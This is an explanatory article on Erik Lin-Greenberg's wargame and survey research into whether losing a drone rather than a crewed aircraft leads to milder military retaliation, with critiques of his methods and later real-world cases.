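# Erik Lin-Greenberg's research on drones, AI and military escalation

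## The question and the comparative wargame

Erik Lin-Greenberg is a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies how new military technology changes what states do in a crisis. Much of his work concerns drones, aircraft that a human operator flies remotely, and some concerns artificial intelligence. His best-known finding is that military personnel who lose a drone to enemy fire choose milder retaliation than those who lose an "inhabited" aircraft, his term for one with people on board.

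Two incidents near the Turkish-Syrian border illustrate the question behind that finding. On 16 October 2015, Turkish warplanes shot down a drone, apparently Russian, that had strayed into Turkish airspace. Moscow took no visible action. On 24 November, a Turkish fighter shot down a Russian attack jet, and one of the two men aboard died. Lin-Greenberg (2019) recounts in *Remote Controlled Restraint* that Russian forces then bombarded Turkish-backed rebels in Syria, struck a Turkish supply convoy from the air and sent warships with long-range air defences to the Mediterranean. President Putin also moved to halt Russian tourism to Turkey, and his government announced sanctions.

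The two shootdowns fall short of an experiment, although they involved the same two countries and the same border, less than six weeks apart. Russia denied having lost anything in October. Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkey shoots down drone near Syria, US suspects Russian origin* carried a defence ministry statement that all Russian drones were operating "as planned". An American official attributed the drone to Russia but, according to DW's *Turkey downs aircraft near Syrian border*, called the information preliminary. A government can hardly retaliate in public for a drone it denies owning, so Moscow's silence might reflect the absence of a pilot or simply the chance to deny the loss. The jet was also a different kind of aircraft and the second loss in a row. Russia was already flying combat missions in Syria that autumn, so it is hard to say how much of the later bombing was retaliation.

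Studying more cases is of limited help. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union and China shot down dozens of American military aircraft outside combat zones. Washington generally refused to acknowledge the drones among them, but it protested or responded more strongly when crewed aircraft were shot down. But the incidents also differed in date, place and mission, and nobody can rerun one without the crew to see whether the response would change.

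### Starting a conflict and escalating one

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or geographic scope of a conflict. Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, pictured it in 1965 as a ladder with 44 rungs. The bottom rung is an "ostensible crisis", followed by diplomatic and economic gestures, then solemn declarations, with open war much further up. A state can escalate by acting more violently (vertical escalation), carrying the conflict to new places (horizontal escalation), or both. Thomas Schelling, an economist who planned wargames for the US government, emphasized thresholds, the lines a state crosses when it commits a new kind of act rather than more of the same.

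Each side may draw those lines differently. Lin-Greenberg treats escalation as a chain of action and reaction in which each side responds to what it thinks the other has just done. A deliberate attack may seem more serious than an accidental one, and an attack with one weapon may seem more serious than an equally damaging attack with another. Drones could therefore affect escalation. The people who fire a missile may see destroying a drone and destroying a crewed aircraft as the same act, while the side that suffers the loss may judge one more serious than the other. He defines escalation as under control so long as the exchanges stay low on the escalation ladder, short of sustained fighting and confined to one area. Skirmishes can continue indefinitely under that definition, so a finding that drones help to control escalation does not mean that they bring peace.

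Most earlier writing on drones dealt instead with whether to use force in the first place. John Kaag and Sarah Kreps argued in *Drone Warfare* (2014) that leaders resort to force more easily when their weapons seem to spare them any losses. Older theories of war suggest the same. Robert Jervis and Stephen Van Evera expected more conflict when technology makes attacking easier, and theorists who model war as a rational choice hold that states fight as long as they expect to gain more than they lose. Drones reduce the expected losses in money and, more importantly, in lives. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Lin-Greenberg compares the MC-12, a crewed reconnaissance plane that costs $17 million, with the similarly capable Predator drone, which costs just over $4 million. He also cites research in which US presidents, national security officials and the American public were all more willing to send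 drones than crews.

None of that settles what a government will do after someone shoots its drone down. A weapon could well make the first step easier and the next one less likely. On this later stage of a crisis the literature was thinner, and its conclusions pulled in different directions:

- Lyall (2020) suggested that drones make it easier to reheat frozen conflicts. Cheap drones working alongside conventional forces help a state to threaten punishment, which gives it a reason to break a stalemate it would otherwise have put up with.
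- Mahnken, Sharp and Kim (2020) argued for "deterrence by detection". Wars often start because one side misjudges what the other has or intends. A drone that spots a mobilisation early lets the threatened state move its own forces in time, and the rival may then think better of attacking.
- Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2016) came down in between. States have vague policies on how to respond to a rival's drones, and vagueness invites misreading and escalation, but the loss of a drone need not lead to either.

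These positions conflict less than they seem to. Lyall's argument concerns a state that wants to change the situation on the ground, while Mahnken and his co-authors consider one that wants to preserve it, so both could be right about their own case. Lin-Greenberg objects that this work was largely conceptual, with little evidence behind it, and did not explain how decision-makers think when choosing a response to a shootdown. Horowitz and his co-authors discussed drone losses but not the reasons behind decision-makers' responses to them.

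Lin-Greenberg's own hypothesis, remote-controlled restraint, is that states retaliate less after losing a drone than after losing an inhabited aircraft. States retaliate for instrumental reasons, to prevent further attacks or protect their reputation for resolve, and for emotional reasons, out of anger and a wish to punish. He expects both motives to be weaker when nobody has died.

Lin-Greenberg came to the problem through his first job, as a US Air Force intelligence officer. He worked at a ground station that supported drone sorties at the height of the war in Afghanistan, where no enemy could contest the sky. He told Zimmerman, in *A new world of warcraft*, that he began to wonder how the United States would respond when "a more advanced adversary" shot down a drone. He left active duty for a doctorate at Columbia University. His 2019 dissertation won the American Political Science Association's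 award for the best dissertation in international relations, law and politics, and grew into his book *The Remote Revolution* (2025). He joined MIT in 2020. MIT's *Erik Lin-Greenberg* page lists him as an associate professor, and he co-directs the Wargaming Lab of the university's Security Studies Program. He also commands an intelligence squadron in the Air Force Reserve.

### How a comparative wargame works

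There is little evidence for testing remote-controlled restraint, because states have only recently begun using drones in crises with each other and governments keep many of the records secret. Even complete records could not show how the same crisis would have gone with the new technology and without it, since each crisis happens only once. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

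Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, explain how political scientists can gather new evidence by running their own wargames or analysing the records of old ones, especially for events that are rare or hard to observe. Their definition, which Tecott (2022) quotes in *Article Review 157*, has four elements and doesn't require a war: human players, a scenario that immerses them, rules, and outcomes that follow from the players' choices. The three researchers base their case for wargames on ecological validity, the degree to which behaviour under test conditions mirrors behaviour in the real world. A game absorbs its players more than a questionnaire does. The players can be professionals who resemble the real decision-makers, they have to argue with one another as a real staff would, and they face the consequences of their decisions.

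An ordinary wargame is still a poor way to find causes. Armed forces use games mainly to prepare officers and refine plans, and in most of them every player receives the same information at the same time. If the players respond mildly to a drone shootdown, the drone may be the reason, or these players might have responded mildly to anything. Some designers vary the scenario, but usually between rounds or between games on different dates. A different decision could then result from the players' experience of an earlier round or from changes in the news between games.

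Lin-Greenberg's answer is the comparative wargame, which Lin-Greenberg (2019), in *Game of Drones*, called an "experimental wargame" and compared to a drug trial. The researcher recruits people with similar backgrounds and randomly assigns them to parallel games that are identical except for one factor, in this case whether the downed aircraft is a drone or has a crew. Teams work on the problem at the same time and without an opposing team. Note-takers record what they decide and how they get there, and the researcher then compares the two sets of games. Random assignment prevents the players and the organiser from steering the more hawkish officers into one version, and simultaneous play means that the day's news reaches all teams alike.

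Each game yields two kinds of data, the plan that the team hands in and the conversation that led to it. Lin-Greenberg searches the conversation for remarks that fit or contradict a hypothesis. Talk of destroying the enemy's missile batteries so that they cannot fire again points to an instrumental driver, and talk of revenge points to an emotional one. He also treats silence as evidence, reasoning that a motive nobody mentions probably mattered less than one that keeps coming up. This inference seems less reliable, because angry officers may still present their case in the professional language of deterrence, and note-takers catch only part of what people say. To reduce the second problem, the note-takers also ask every team the same questions after play.

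### What the method gains and gives up

In a survey experiment, respondents read randomly assigned versions of a scenario and pick an answer. The game comes closer to how a military staff works. Players have to persuade their colleagues within a time limit, and they can propose anything they like instead of choosing from a list. But games produce few observations. Lin-Greenberg says the ideal would be hundreds of simultaneous games, enough to measure an average effect. The drone study had 28 participants in seven teams, and because the members of a team decide together, it has only seven observations.

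With seven teams, only a clean split, in which every team that lost a crewed aircraft called for airstrikes and no other team did, would be hard to dismiss as luck. Suppose that three of the teams would have called for airstrikes whatever kind of aircraft they had lost. There are 35 ways to choose which three teams play the version with the crew, so chance alone would put exactly those three there once in 35 draws. Even a clean split would give little idea of how large the effect is among officers in general. Other researchers have reached bigger samples by recruiting students and online players, but they usually lose the face-to-face argument among experts that made a game attractive.

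Unlike a historical case study, a wargame can hold constant conditions that vary between historical cases, and its records are open, but its crises aren't real. Lin-Greenberg concedes that hypothetical situations and compressed timelines may make players more willing to take risks than they would be in an actual crisis. This matters less for a comparison than for a forecast, because the difference between the two sets of teams can remain even if every team is somewhat too bold. It would shrink only if the game raised one set's boldness more than the other's. No game can rule that out, since officers who readily call for airstrikes over an imaginary dead crew might hesitate over a real one, knowing the other side might retaliate.

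Tecott, then at the US Naval War College, makes the same point more strongly. Games may well be more realistic than surveys but still not realistic enough, particularly when the real stakes would be destroyed cities. She adds that a result may hold only for the particular path to war that the players read about at the start. Games also take a great deal of effort, and she would not use them where good real-world data exist. She also worries about adjudication, which means deciding what happens when two sides' moves collide. The people who do it are often in a hurry, and some steer the game toward the outcome they want. Lin-Greenberg's drone games avoid this problem because each team responds to a fixed script rather than to an opponent. But his players therefore never see how the enemy answers their plan, so the games fall short on the last of the four advantages that he and his co-authors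 claim for the method.

Lin-Greenberg and his co-authors hold that wargames are better at explaining why something happened than at predicting what will happen, and he repeats in his own articles that games are not predictive. Tecott finds this too modest. She argues that if a well-designed game, played many times, identifies a cause of restraint, it should change our estimate of how likely restraint is when that cause is present again. Her argument is stronger, as long as "prediction" means a change in the odds. Remote-controlled restraint is itself the claim that a milder response is more likely when the aircraft has no crew aboard, and it would be of little use to a planner otherwise. But seven games cannot establish how much more likely, or how a given president would respond on a given day.

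Partly for that reason, Lin-Greenberg supplemented the games with a survey experiment on military officers. The survey included far more participants than the seven teams in the games, but officers have no more at stake when answering a questionnaire than when playing a wargame.

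## What teams did when a drone was shot down

Lin-Greenberg ran the drone games in the autumn of 2017, at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and at Harvard University. The full account appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in 2022 as *Wargame of Drones*, which splits remote-controlled restraint into three hypotheses. After losing a drone rather than an inhabited aircraft, national security decision-makers should:

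- talk less about a need to weaken the rival's forces or to protect their own country's reputation for resolve (weaker instrumental drivers)
- talk less about punishment or revenge, and take fewer risks (weaker emotional drivers)
- retaliate less severely.

The third hypothesis could be right even if one of the others is wrong, and that is partly what happened in the games.

### The scenario

The players read about two invented Central Asian states. Dakastan, a US ally, hosts an American air base and pumps oil near its border with Katunia, an autocracy that accuses it of theft. Katunian units harass the oil workers, and a militant group with suspected Katunian backing has bombed a pipeline. Lin-Greenberg used fictional countries so that officers could take part without fear of revealing classified information. He gave them background reading on both sides' forces, politics and diplomatic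 partners so that the crisis wouldn't feel abstract.

In the scenario, a Katunian missile shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance plane flying along the border, inside Dakastan. The wreckage falls in Katunia, where state television shows pictures of it and the defence minister praises the troops who fired. Four teams read that the plane was an MQ-1 Predator drone, while three read that it was an MC-12 whose crew of four had died.

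Each team of three to five people played a planning cell at a regional air operations centre and had 30 minutes to advise the commander on what to do about the wreckage and whether and how to retaliate. All 28 players had military experience, but half were enlisted and only six held a rank equivalent to major or above. Half the players had worked in air defence or with drones, so they could answer their teammates' technical questions.

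Lin-Greenberg checked the note-takers' records of each team against his hypotheses. He expected a drone team, for example, to say little about the cost of the loss and a good deal about the danger of provoking Katunia. He ranked the plans by severity, with strikes highest, then a show of force, then a diplomatic rebuke.

### What the teams recommended

All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes. None of the four teams that lost a drone did.

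The drone teams still wanted to respond. One team moved later flights away from the border and asked diplomats to condemn the shootdown. Another proposed a condemnation at the United Nations and threatened sanctions unless Katunia withdrew its anti-aircraft systems from the border. It also planned fighter escorts for future drones and threatened force if Katunia fired again. A third combined a formal protest with a higher alert level and another reconnaissance flight. In his dissertation, Lin-Greenberg reports that the fourth team had agreed to destroy the missile site, but its members began to fear that a strike would make matters worse and chose a show of force near the contested area instead.

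The teams that lost a crew also tried to limit the damage. One argued at length over whether to move forces into position first, hit one missile site or destroy a whole company of them. It settled on a single site and planned to hit it from Dakastani airspace. Another considered missile launchers but chose aircraft hangars, because the launchers were hard to find and striking them might kill Katunian soldiers. The third planned to attack only forces that got in the way of recovering the bodies.

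Two of these teams sent troops into Katunia to recover the remains. One player said, "We look weak if we don't get bodies." The team that had chosen the missile site sent a diplomatic request instead, partly because it assumed the Katunians had already moved the bodies. Among the drone teams, two left the wreckage where it was and one asked for it back. The fourth would recover or destroy it only "if easy", although in the dissertation's version this team also only asked for its return.

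Lin-Greenberg treats a recovery mission as a sign that a team was willing to take risks, and he links that willingness to emotion. But the drone teams had no bodies to recover, so their caution over a wrecked Predator is weak evidence of how angry they were.

### Why the teams differed

Lin-Greenberg also tallied which concerns came up in each team's discussion:

| Concern | Drone teams (of 4) | Crew teams (of 3) |
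|---|---|---|
| Wish to weaken Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Fear that retaliation would cause unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Worry about looking weak | 3 | 2 |
| Wish to punish | 0 | 2 |

Lin-Greenberg's first hypothesis was only half right. The teams differed as he expected in how much they wanted to weaken Katunia's forces, but not in how much they worried about reputation. He had predicted that teams would worry little about reputation after losing a drone, and he acknowledges that the drone teams worried more than expected about the consequences of doing nothing. Several players thought that Katunia would take advantage of inaction, and teams feared that the next target might have people on board.

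The drone teams differed in how much they were prepared to risk for their reputation. One team decided that, in an officer's words, "We are not going to war over a Predator." Another hoped that a show of force would signal that the United States could destroy the missile site if it wanted to.

The evidence on emotion is thinner. Players who had lost a drone joked about it (one asked, "Where do you bury the survivors?"), while those who had lost a crew spoke more harshly, and two of their three teams talked of punishment. Yet nobody used words such as "reprisal" or "vengeance". Lin-Greenberg suggests that training in the law of armed conflict may discourage such language. That is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because angry talk counts as support and its absence can be attributed to training. He concludes that the discussions centred on instrumental concerns.

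### Whether chance could explain the split

If the type of aircraft made no difference, there would be a 1 in 35 chance of a split this clean. Lin-Greenberg did not calculate these odds, and he claims no statistical inference from seven games.

That figure depends heavily on how one classifies a single team. The team that planned to attack only forces obstructing the recovery was not retaliating for the shootdown, and without bodies to recover it would have had no such plan. If it does not count, two striking teams remain, and the chance that both would have received the crew version is 3 in 21, or 1 in 7. If the drone team that first agreed to destroy the missile site had kept to its decision, four teams would have recommended strikes, and the chance that all three crew versions went to teams among those four would be 4 in 35, about 1 in 9.

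The order of play is another possible explanation. Each team worked through several scenarios, and the schedule in Lin-Greenberg's dissertation shows that all four drone teams faced the shootdown in the second round, while all three crew teams faced it in the third. The crew teams had just spent a round deciding how to respond to a Katunian attack aircraft that was heading for their base and ignoring radio calls. That extra provocation, or the extra practice working together, could have made them more willing to strike.

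The order probably does not account for the whole difference. Lin-Greenberg quotes arguments for striking that are about dead Americans and future shootdowns, not the earlier intruder. But he could have removed the doubt by having some teams of each kind face the shootdown in each round.

### A missing crew or four deaths

The most important confound is that the scenario compares the loss of a drone with the deaths of four crew members. In the crew version, Katunian television also broadcast images of the bodies. No team played a version in which the crew survived, so the games cannot show whether officers respond more strongly whenever an enemy fires on people or only when people die.

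In a survey experiment, Lin-Greenberg asked 158 US military officers how they would respond if a rival shot down an American aircraft. Some read that it was a drone, and the rest that it was an inhabited aircraft whose pilot had been killed, captured or rescued. They chose one of five responses, scored from 1 to 5: no action, a diplomatic protest, economic sanctions, a show of force, or a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, officers who read about the drone chose milder responses than those who read about the inhabited aircraft, even when the pilot survived. Lin-Greenberg concludes that officers see drones and inhabited aircraft as different in kind and do not respond to deaths alone.

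For effect sizes there is an earlier survey of 78 officers in Lin-Greenberg's dissertation, which used the same five responses. The two samples may overlap, so the earlier survey is not necessarily independent confirmation. It compared a U-2 spy plane with a Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone:

| Version | Officers | Mean response (1 to 5) | Chose an airstrike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot killed | 21 | 4.24 | 57% |
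| Pilot captured | 19 | 3.74 | 26% |
| Pilot rescued | 19 | 3.68 | 32% |
| Drone | 19 | 3.11 | 21% |

(One of the dissertation's tables gives the mean for a rescued pilot as 3.865, but the individual answers and the regression both yield 3.68.)

The gap between the dead-pilot and drone groups is 1.13 points, about three times its standard error of 0.36, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gaps for captured and rescued pilots are about half as large, at 0.63 and 0.58. Each has a standard error of 0.37, and neither is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Lin-Greenberg does not pool these two groups, but doing so gives a gap of 0.61, which is still just short of significance.

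The case in which the pilot was rescued is a better comparison for the drone shootdown, because a captured pilot gives officers a separate reason to hold back. One officer wrote that the aim was to get the pilot released and that an attack was unlikely to achieve this.

Lin-Greenberg ran the same experiment on 1,609 members of the American public, recruited online, which produced a much more precise estimate. He also varied the rival's strength. The gap between the rescued-pilot and drone conditions was 0.63 points when the rival was weak and 0.68 when it was strong, with a standard error of about 0.11. That is around 70 per cent of the gap between the dead-pilot and drone conditions. Among the public, at least, having a person on board matters even if nobody dies. Lin-Greenberg's explanation is that a rival who fires on an inhabited aircraft has shown a willingness to kill, and people may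 put the pilot's survival down to luck.

Support for airstrikes, the response that separated the teams in the games, depended more on whether the pilot died. Of the 78 officers surveyed, 57 per cent of those who read about a dead pilot chose an airstrike, compared with 29 per cent of those whose pilot survived and 21 per cent of those who lost a drone. If the wargame players thought in the same way, the four deaths explain more of the split between strikes and no strikes than the presence of a crew does. The drone teams in the games also look unusually uniform compared with the survey, in which four of the 19 officers who lost a drone wanted an airstrike and one respondent wrote that the type of aircraft "should be immaterial to the policy response".

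The officers' written reasons fit the discussions in the games. Concern for American resolve or interests was the main reason for 42 per cent of those who lost a drone, the same share as when the pilot was captured or rescued. The share was 65 per cent when the pilot died. Few officers mentioned emotions in any version.

### Who played and what they lost

Everyone in the games had a US military background, and 92 per cent of the 78 officers in the earlier survey were from the Air Force. In a real crisis, elected leaders, who have voters to consider, would probably make the decision. Lin-Greenberg replies that military staffs draft the options from which civilians choose and sometimes act before anyone asks them to. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, for example, Soviet officers shot down an American plane without Moscow's authorisation. This is a good reason to study officers, but it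 does not show that a president would agree with them, let alone Chinese or Iranian officers. Lin-Greenberg recommends further games with civilian officials and with players from other countries.

The Predator was also cheap and old, which made its loss easier to accept. The US Air Force retired it the year after the games. One player called it mostly disposable, and another joked that Katunia was helping to clear out old stock. An officer on one of the drone teams said that losing an extremely sensitive aircraft could justify sending in special forces or carrying out a strike. Restraint may therefore be weaker than it was in the games when the drone is full of secret equipment.

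Shooting down a drone seems to draw a milder response even when the drone is expensive. The Global Hawk in the earlier survey costs far more than a Predator, but officers still chose milder responses to its loss, on average, than to the loss of a U-2 whose pilot had died. In 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy drone worth $130 million. President Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" had anyone been on board, and the United States responded with a cyberattack rather than physical force.

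The games had no opposing team, so they measured only the first response to a shootdown. Some of the mild responses could have led to harsher ones. The team that wanted fighter escorts would have put pilots within reach of the missiles that had just destroyed a drone, and its threat to use force next time would have made a second loss harder to ignore. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if a rival keeps shooting down drones, and sooner in a country that has few of them.

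## Whether drones make conflict more frequent but milder

In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) argues that governments with drones are more willing to send forces into a crisis, and that rivals are more willing to fire on those drones than on crewed aircraft, but that each incident is less likely to escalate. He calls the result "more but milder conflicts".

Lin-Greenberg gives three reasons why drones could make conflict milder. Drones collect intelligence that may prevent a larger clash, a drone attack is less of an affront to the target's honour than an attack by a crewed aircraft, and states retaliate less for a lost drone than for a lost crew. He has much more evidence about attacks on drones than about attacks by them, and a good deal of the evidence about lost drones first appeared in his 2019 dissertation.

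### Sending drones and shooting at them

In one round of the wargames, seven teams chose an aircraft to watch the Katunian border. According to Lin-Greenberg's dissertation, six sent only a Predator drone, and the seventh wanted to add a crewed MC-12. One player did not want "a Gary Powers incident", referring to the American pilot captured in 1960 after the Soviet Union shot down his U-2 spy plane. Because the teams were not deciding whether to fly at all, their choices show that officers will use a drone in place of a crewed aircraft, but not that drones lead them to fly missions that would not otherwise have happened.

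Declassified records come closer to showing that drones led to extra missions. In October 1969 Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, offered President Nixon a choice of four aircraft for spy flights over southern China. Two were drones, the Firebee and the much faster TAGBOARD, and two had crews, the U-2 and the SR-71. Kissinger put the risk of losing a TAGBOARD or an SR-71 at virtually zero and rated the Firebee about as likely to survive as the U-2. The only ticks on the form, probably Nixon's, are beside the drones. Nixon authorised four TAGBOARD flights, none of which brought back pictures. Lin-Greenberg thinks the flights would probably not have happened without drones.

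Officials sometimes preferred crewed aircraft to drones. They kept sending U-2s over Cuba after the missile crisis, partly because a drone photographed a narrower strip of ground. They also expected the Cubans to fire on drones sooner.

Lin-Greenberg tested that expectation in the dissertation's survey of 78 officers. In the scenario, an adversary's attack aircraft was approaching a coalition base in the Middle East and ignoring radio calls. Half of the officers read that it was a Su-25, a crewed jet, and half that it was a Shahed 129, an Iranian drone. They picked the strongest response they considered appropriate. In the drone group, 51 per cent chose to shoot the aircraft down, compared with 10 per cent in the jet group. The book repeats the finding that officers were five times as likely to shoot down the drone. But only four officers chose to shoot down the jet, so the ratio is imprecise,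 with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 13. Among 303 members of the public, 36 per cent chose to shoot down the drone and 9 per cent the jet.

Lin-Greenberg suspects that people who would care little about losing their own drone expect a rival to care just as little. No officer said so outright, though some wrote that shooting down a drone would not escalate matters because nobody would die. In the drone group, 59 per cent wrote about hostile intent or the need to defend the base, compared with 36 per cent in the jet group, where one officer suggested that the pilot might "be having radio problems". Officers seem to give a pilot, but not a drone, the benefit of the doubt. If so, they may shoot down drones because they feel more threatened, and not just because shooting seems safe.

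The gap was narrower in the wargames, where the intruder was either a Su-25 jet or a CH-4 attack drone. All three teams that faced the jet sent fighters to escort it away. Three of the four that faced the drone also sent fighters, but only one planned to escort it back to the border. Teams facing the drone mostly skipped warning shots and were quicker to shoot. A fighter pilot on one of these teams explained that nobody is on board a drone to see a warning shot.

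### Three reasons for restraint

The case for better intelligence rests largely on Israel's "campaign between wars", a policy of small strikes meant to postpone the next big war. Yaakov Amidror, a former national security adviser, told Lin-Greenberg that drones "allow states to do many little things instead of going to war". In January 2009, for example, Israeli drones reportedly tracked and bombed a convoy in Sudan carrying Iranian rockets towards Gaza, killing 43 smugglers. Lin-Greenberg argues that the rockets would otherwise have reached Gaza and led to larger Israeli reprisals. He may be right, but nobody can observe the fighting the strike supposedly prevented, and much of the testimony comes from people who helped run the policy.

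Good intelligence can also give a government a target. In February 1992 an Israeli drone followed the Hezbollah leader Abbas al-Moussawi to gather information for a planned kidnapping. The quality of the pictures helped persuade the prime minister to approve killing him the same day. Attack helicopters killed Moussawi, his wife, his son and four others. Hezbollah responded by shelling Israel and attacking its embassy in Buenos Aires. Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that such killings can trigger escalation, but cites analysts who regard the reprisals as limited.

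The argument about honour has the least support. It is not among the four mechanisms in Lin-Greenberg's dissertation, and he did not ask people in any of its experiments how they would respond to a drone strike on their own country. In a footnote, he left it to future research whether retaliation for an assassination depends on the type of aircraft used. Hamas fired rockets into Israel after a drone operation killed its military chief, Ahmed Jabari, in 2012, but his death probably mattered more to Hamas than the type of aircraft.

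The evidence that losing a drone leads to milder retaliation includes the wargames, the surveys of officers and the larger survey of 1,609 Americans. According to the dissertation, 8 per cent of those in the larger survey who read about a lost drone wanted an airstrike, compared with 27 per cent of those who read about a dead pilot. The most popular response in the drone group was a diplomatic protest, at 41 per cent, and only 15 per cent chose to do nothing. More than a third of the group explained that little was at stake, with one writing "No Blood, No Foul."

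### Losses in real crises

China claimed to have shot down five American drones by the end of April 1965 and put the wreckage on display in Beijing. Washington had decided beforehand not to comment. When North Korea shot down a crewed EC-121 reconnaissance plane in April 1969, killing 31 Americans, Nixon's staff drafted a speech announcing an air attack. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy had approved in advance a strike on any missile site in Cuba that shot down a crewed U-2.

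Neither attack took place, although a U-2 pilot did die over Cuba. Nixon instead sent a fleet with four aircraft carriers towards Korea, because his advisers feared a second war in Asia. Lin-Greenberg counts these cases as support because the loss of a crew brought the United States close to using force. They are weaker evidence that it responded differently to losing a crew than to losing a drone. The comparison is also uneven, since the drones had violated Chinese airspace while the EC-121 was in international airspace.

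Deniability probably explains part of the silence about the drones. Between 1962 and 1965, China shot down four U-2s flown by Taiwanese pilots in partnership with the United States. Taiwan took responsibility, and Washington did not get involved. The planes carried people, but no Americans whose loss the US government had to explain.

Israel responded much more forcefully in February 2018, after Syria shot down an Israeli F-16. It bombed radar and missile sites across Syria, even though the pilot survived. The dissertation says Israel reportedly destroyed more than half of Syria's air defences, and the book uses the same figure, but the headline cited in the dissertation reads "nearly half". By contrast, when Sudan announced in 2015 that it had shot down an Israeli drone, Israel took no visible action. But the 2018 fighting began with a drone. Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered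 its airspace, then bombed the Syrian base from which Iran was controlling it, and lost the F-16 during that raid. A drone incursion was therefore enough to provoke an attack on another country's territory.

Iran's shootdown of a US Navy drone on 20 June 2019 is the nearest thing to a real-world test of the wargame result. President Trump approved strikes on Iranian radar and missile sites, then called them off at the last moment. He said he had learned that about 150 people might die, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. US Cyber Command instead attacked computer systems that Iran used to control its missiles. Schleusener, in *Bringing Democratic Accountability To Remote Weapons*, argues that the absence of American casualties made it politically easier for Washington to step back. Trump's explanation supports that reading. Still, he came closer to bombing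 Iran than most of the wargame's drone teams came to bombing Katunia, and one case cannot show what he would have done if a crew had died.

### New rungs on the ladder

A cyberattack is hard to place on Kahn's escalation ladder. Lin-Greenberg (2023), in *Evaluating Escalation*, objects that researchers usually compare one new technology with "traditional" forces, so they cannot rank the new technologies against each other. He proposes ranking actions by how physically present and how visible the means a state uses are. He surveyed foreign policy experts from several countries and used their answers to build a ladder on which more present and more visible actions rank higher. By that logic, Trump's cyberattack was a step down from the airstrikes he cancelled, regardless of how much damage each would have done. Lin-Greenberg also concludes that widely used datasets of military disputes need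 finer categories. A dataset that groups different means together could hide the difference he is studying.

In the book he argues that drones add rungs to the escalation ladder. Leaders who once had to choose between doing nothing and risking a crew can now send a drone. Whether this calms a crisis depends on what the leader would otherwise have done. Sending a drone is a milder step than sending a crewed bomber, but it is an escalation if the leader would otherwise have done nothing.

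### Attacks by drones since 2024

Amer Alnajar, who reviewed the book, points out that its systematic case studies stop in May 2022. The later record is mixed.

Russian flights into NATO territory support the claim that states are readier to shoot at drones than at crewed aircraft. According to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, published in November 2025, NATO countries typically try to shoot down Russian drones that enter their airspace. When three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace that September, NATO aircraft intercepted them without firing. Russia did not retaliate for the drones it lost over Poland the same month. The diplomatic response was no milder for drones, however. Poland called for formal consultations among the allies over the drones, and Estonia did the same over the jets.

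Using a drone spares the attacker from risking a pilot, but an attack that kills people can still provoke a large response. In January 2024 an Iran-backed militia's drone killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan. Five days later the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. It did not attack Iran itself, and Lin-Greenberg's main theory covers crises between states, not attacks by militias. But the strikes were far larger than any US response to the loss of a drone.

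Iran's barrage of April 2024 is harder to interpret. Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel after an Israeli airstrike killed Iranian officers in Damascus. Israel and its partners intercepted nearly all of them, and Israel replied with a small strike near Isfahan. The successful defence explains the mild reply at least as well as the use of drones does, and the barrage included over 100 ballistic missiles. The book gives the episode a single sentence, Alnajar notes, and leaves out Russia's bombardment of Ukrainian cities with Shahed drones. Lin-Greenberg told MIT News that he considers drones revolutionary in crises "below the threshold of war", which is a fair answer on Ukraine but does not cover April 2024.

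### Adding up frequency and severity

Alnajar's main objection is that Lin-Greenberg studies one incident at a time but gives advice about whole conflicts. Lin-Greenberg never weighs the greater frequency of incidents against their lower risk of escalation to work out whether drones increase or reduce violence overall.

The dissertation's surveys allow a rough estimate of how likely an airstrike is after an aircraft enters a rival's airspace, assuming both governments behave like the people surveyed. The estimate is the chance that the rival shoots down the aircraft multiplied by the chance that the aircraft's owner then retaliates with an airstrike.

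| | Officers: drone | Officers: crewed aircraft | Public: drone | Public: crewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would shoot down the intruder | 51% | 10% | 36% | 9% |
| Would answer a shootdown with an airstrike | 21% | 57% | 8% | 27% |
| Both steps | 11% | 6% | 3% | 2% |

(The figures for retaliation over a crewed aircraft assume that the pilot died.)

On these figures, sending a drone would not make an airstrike less likely, because the greater readiness to shoot cancels out the milder retaliation. The calculation is crude because it combines two different scenarios, uses Americans to stand in for both sides, and relies on so few officers that the gap between 11 and 6 per cent may be due to chance. It also leaves out the crews who would have died. But it counts only one flight, and if governments fly more missions when they have drones, the total number of airstrikes would rise further.

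Lin-Greenberg does not claim that drones prevent war. He calls his predictions "probabilistic rather than deterministic" and warns of moral hazard, meaning that leaders take more risks when failure would hurt them less. Alnajar also quotes his concession that drones "reduce the bargaining range" for a peaceful settlement. In the standard model, two states dispute something worth 1. The first would win a war with probability *p*, and war would inflict losses of *a* on the first and *b* on the second. The first state prefers a settlement to war if it gets more than *p* − *a*, and the second does if the first gets less than *p* + *b*. The range of settlements acceptable to both is therefore *a* + *b* wide, and it shrinks when drones reduce the losses from fighting.

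Three pages after that concession, Lin-Greenberg suggests reconsidering restrictions on drone exports. Alnajar objects that Lin-Greenberg's caveats omit the narrower bargaining range. Easier exports would make sense if buyers used drones in place of crewed aircraft, but would be riskier if buyers used them to start fights they would otherwise have avoided. Azerbaijan relied on drones in its 2020 war with Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh, which killed thousands of soldiers. The evidence from the United States and Israel is a weak guide to how such buyers would behave. In his dissertation, Lin-Greenberg noted that both countries are democracies with professional militaries under civilian control and called for tests in other kinds of state.

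Mild incidents also attract less scrutiny at home. Schleusener worries that voters and legislators will pay less attention to the use of force when none of their own troops are at risk. In the United States, the armed services committees in Congress oversee military operations while the intelligence committees oversee covert ones, often in greater secrecy, and drone strikes have moved between the two systems. Schleusener wants Congress to require a named human decision-maker for every lethal action by a remote or autonomous system, and to make the authority for semi-autonomous weapons expire unless Congress renews it every two years. Such rules would restore some of the political constraints on starting an operation, but a president could still ignore the loss of a drone.

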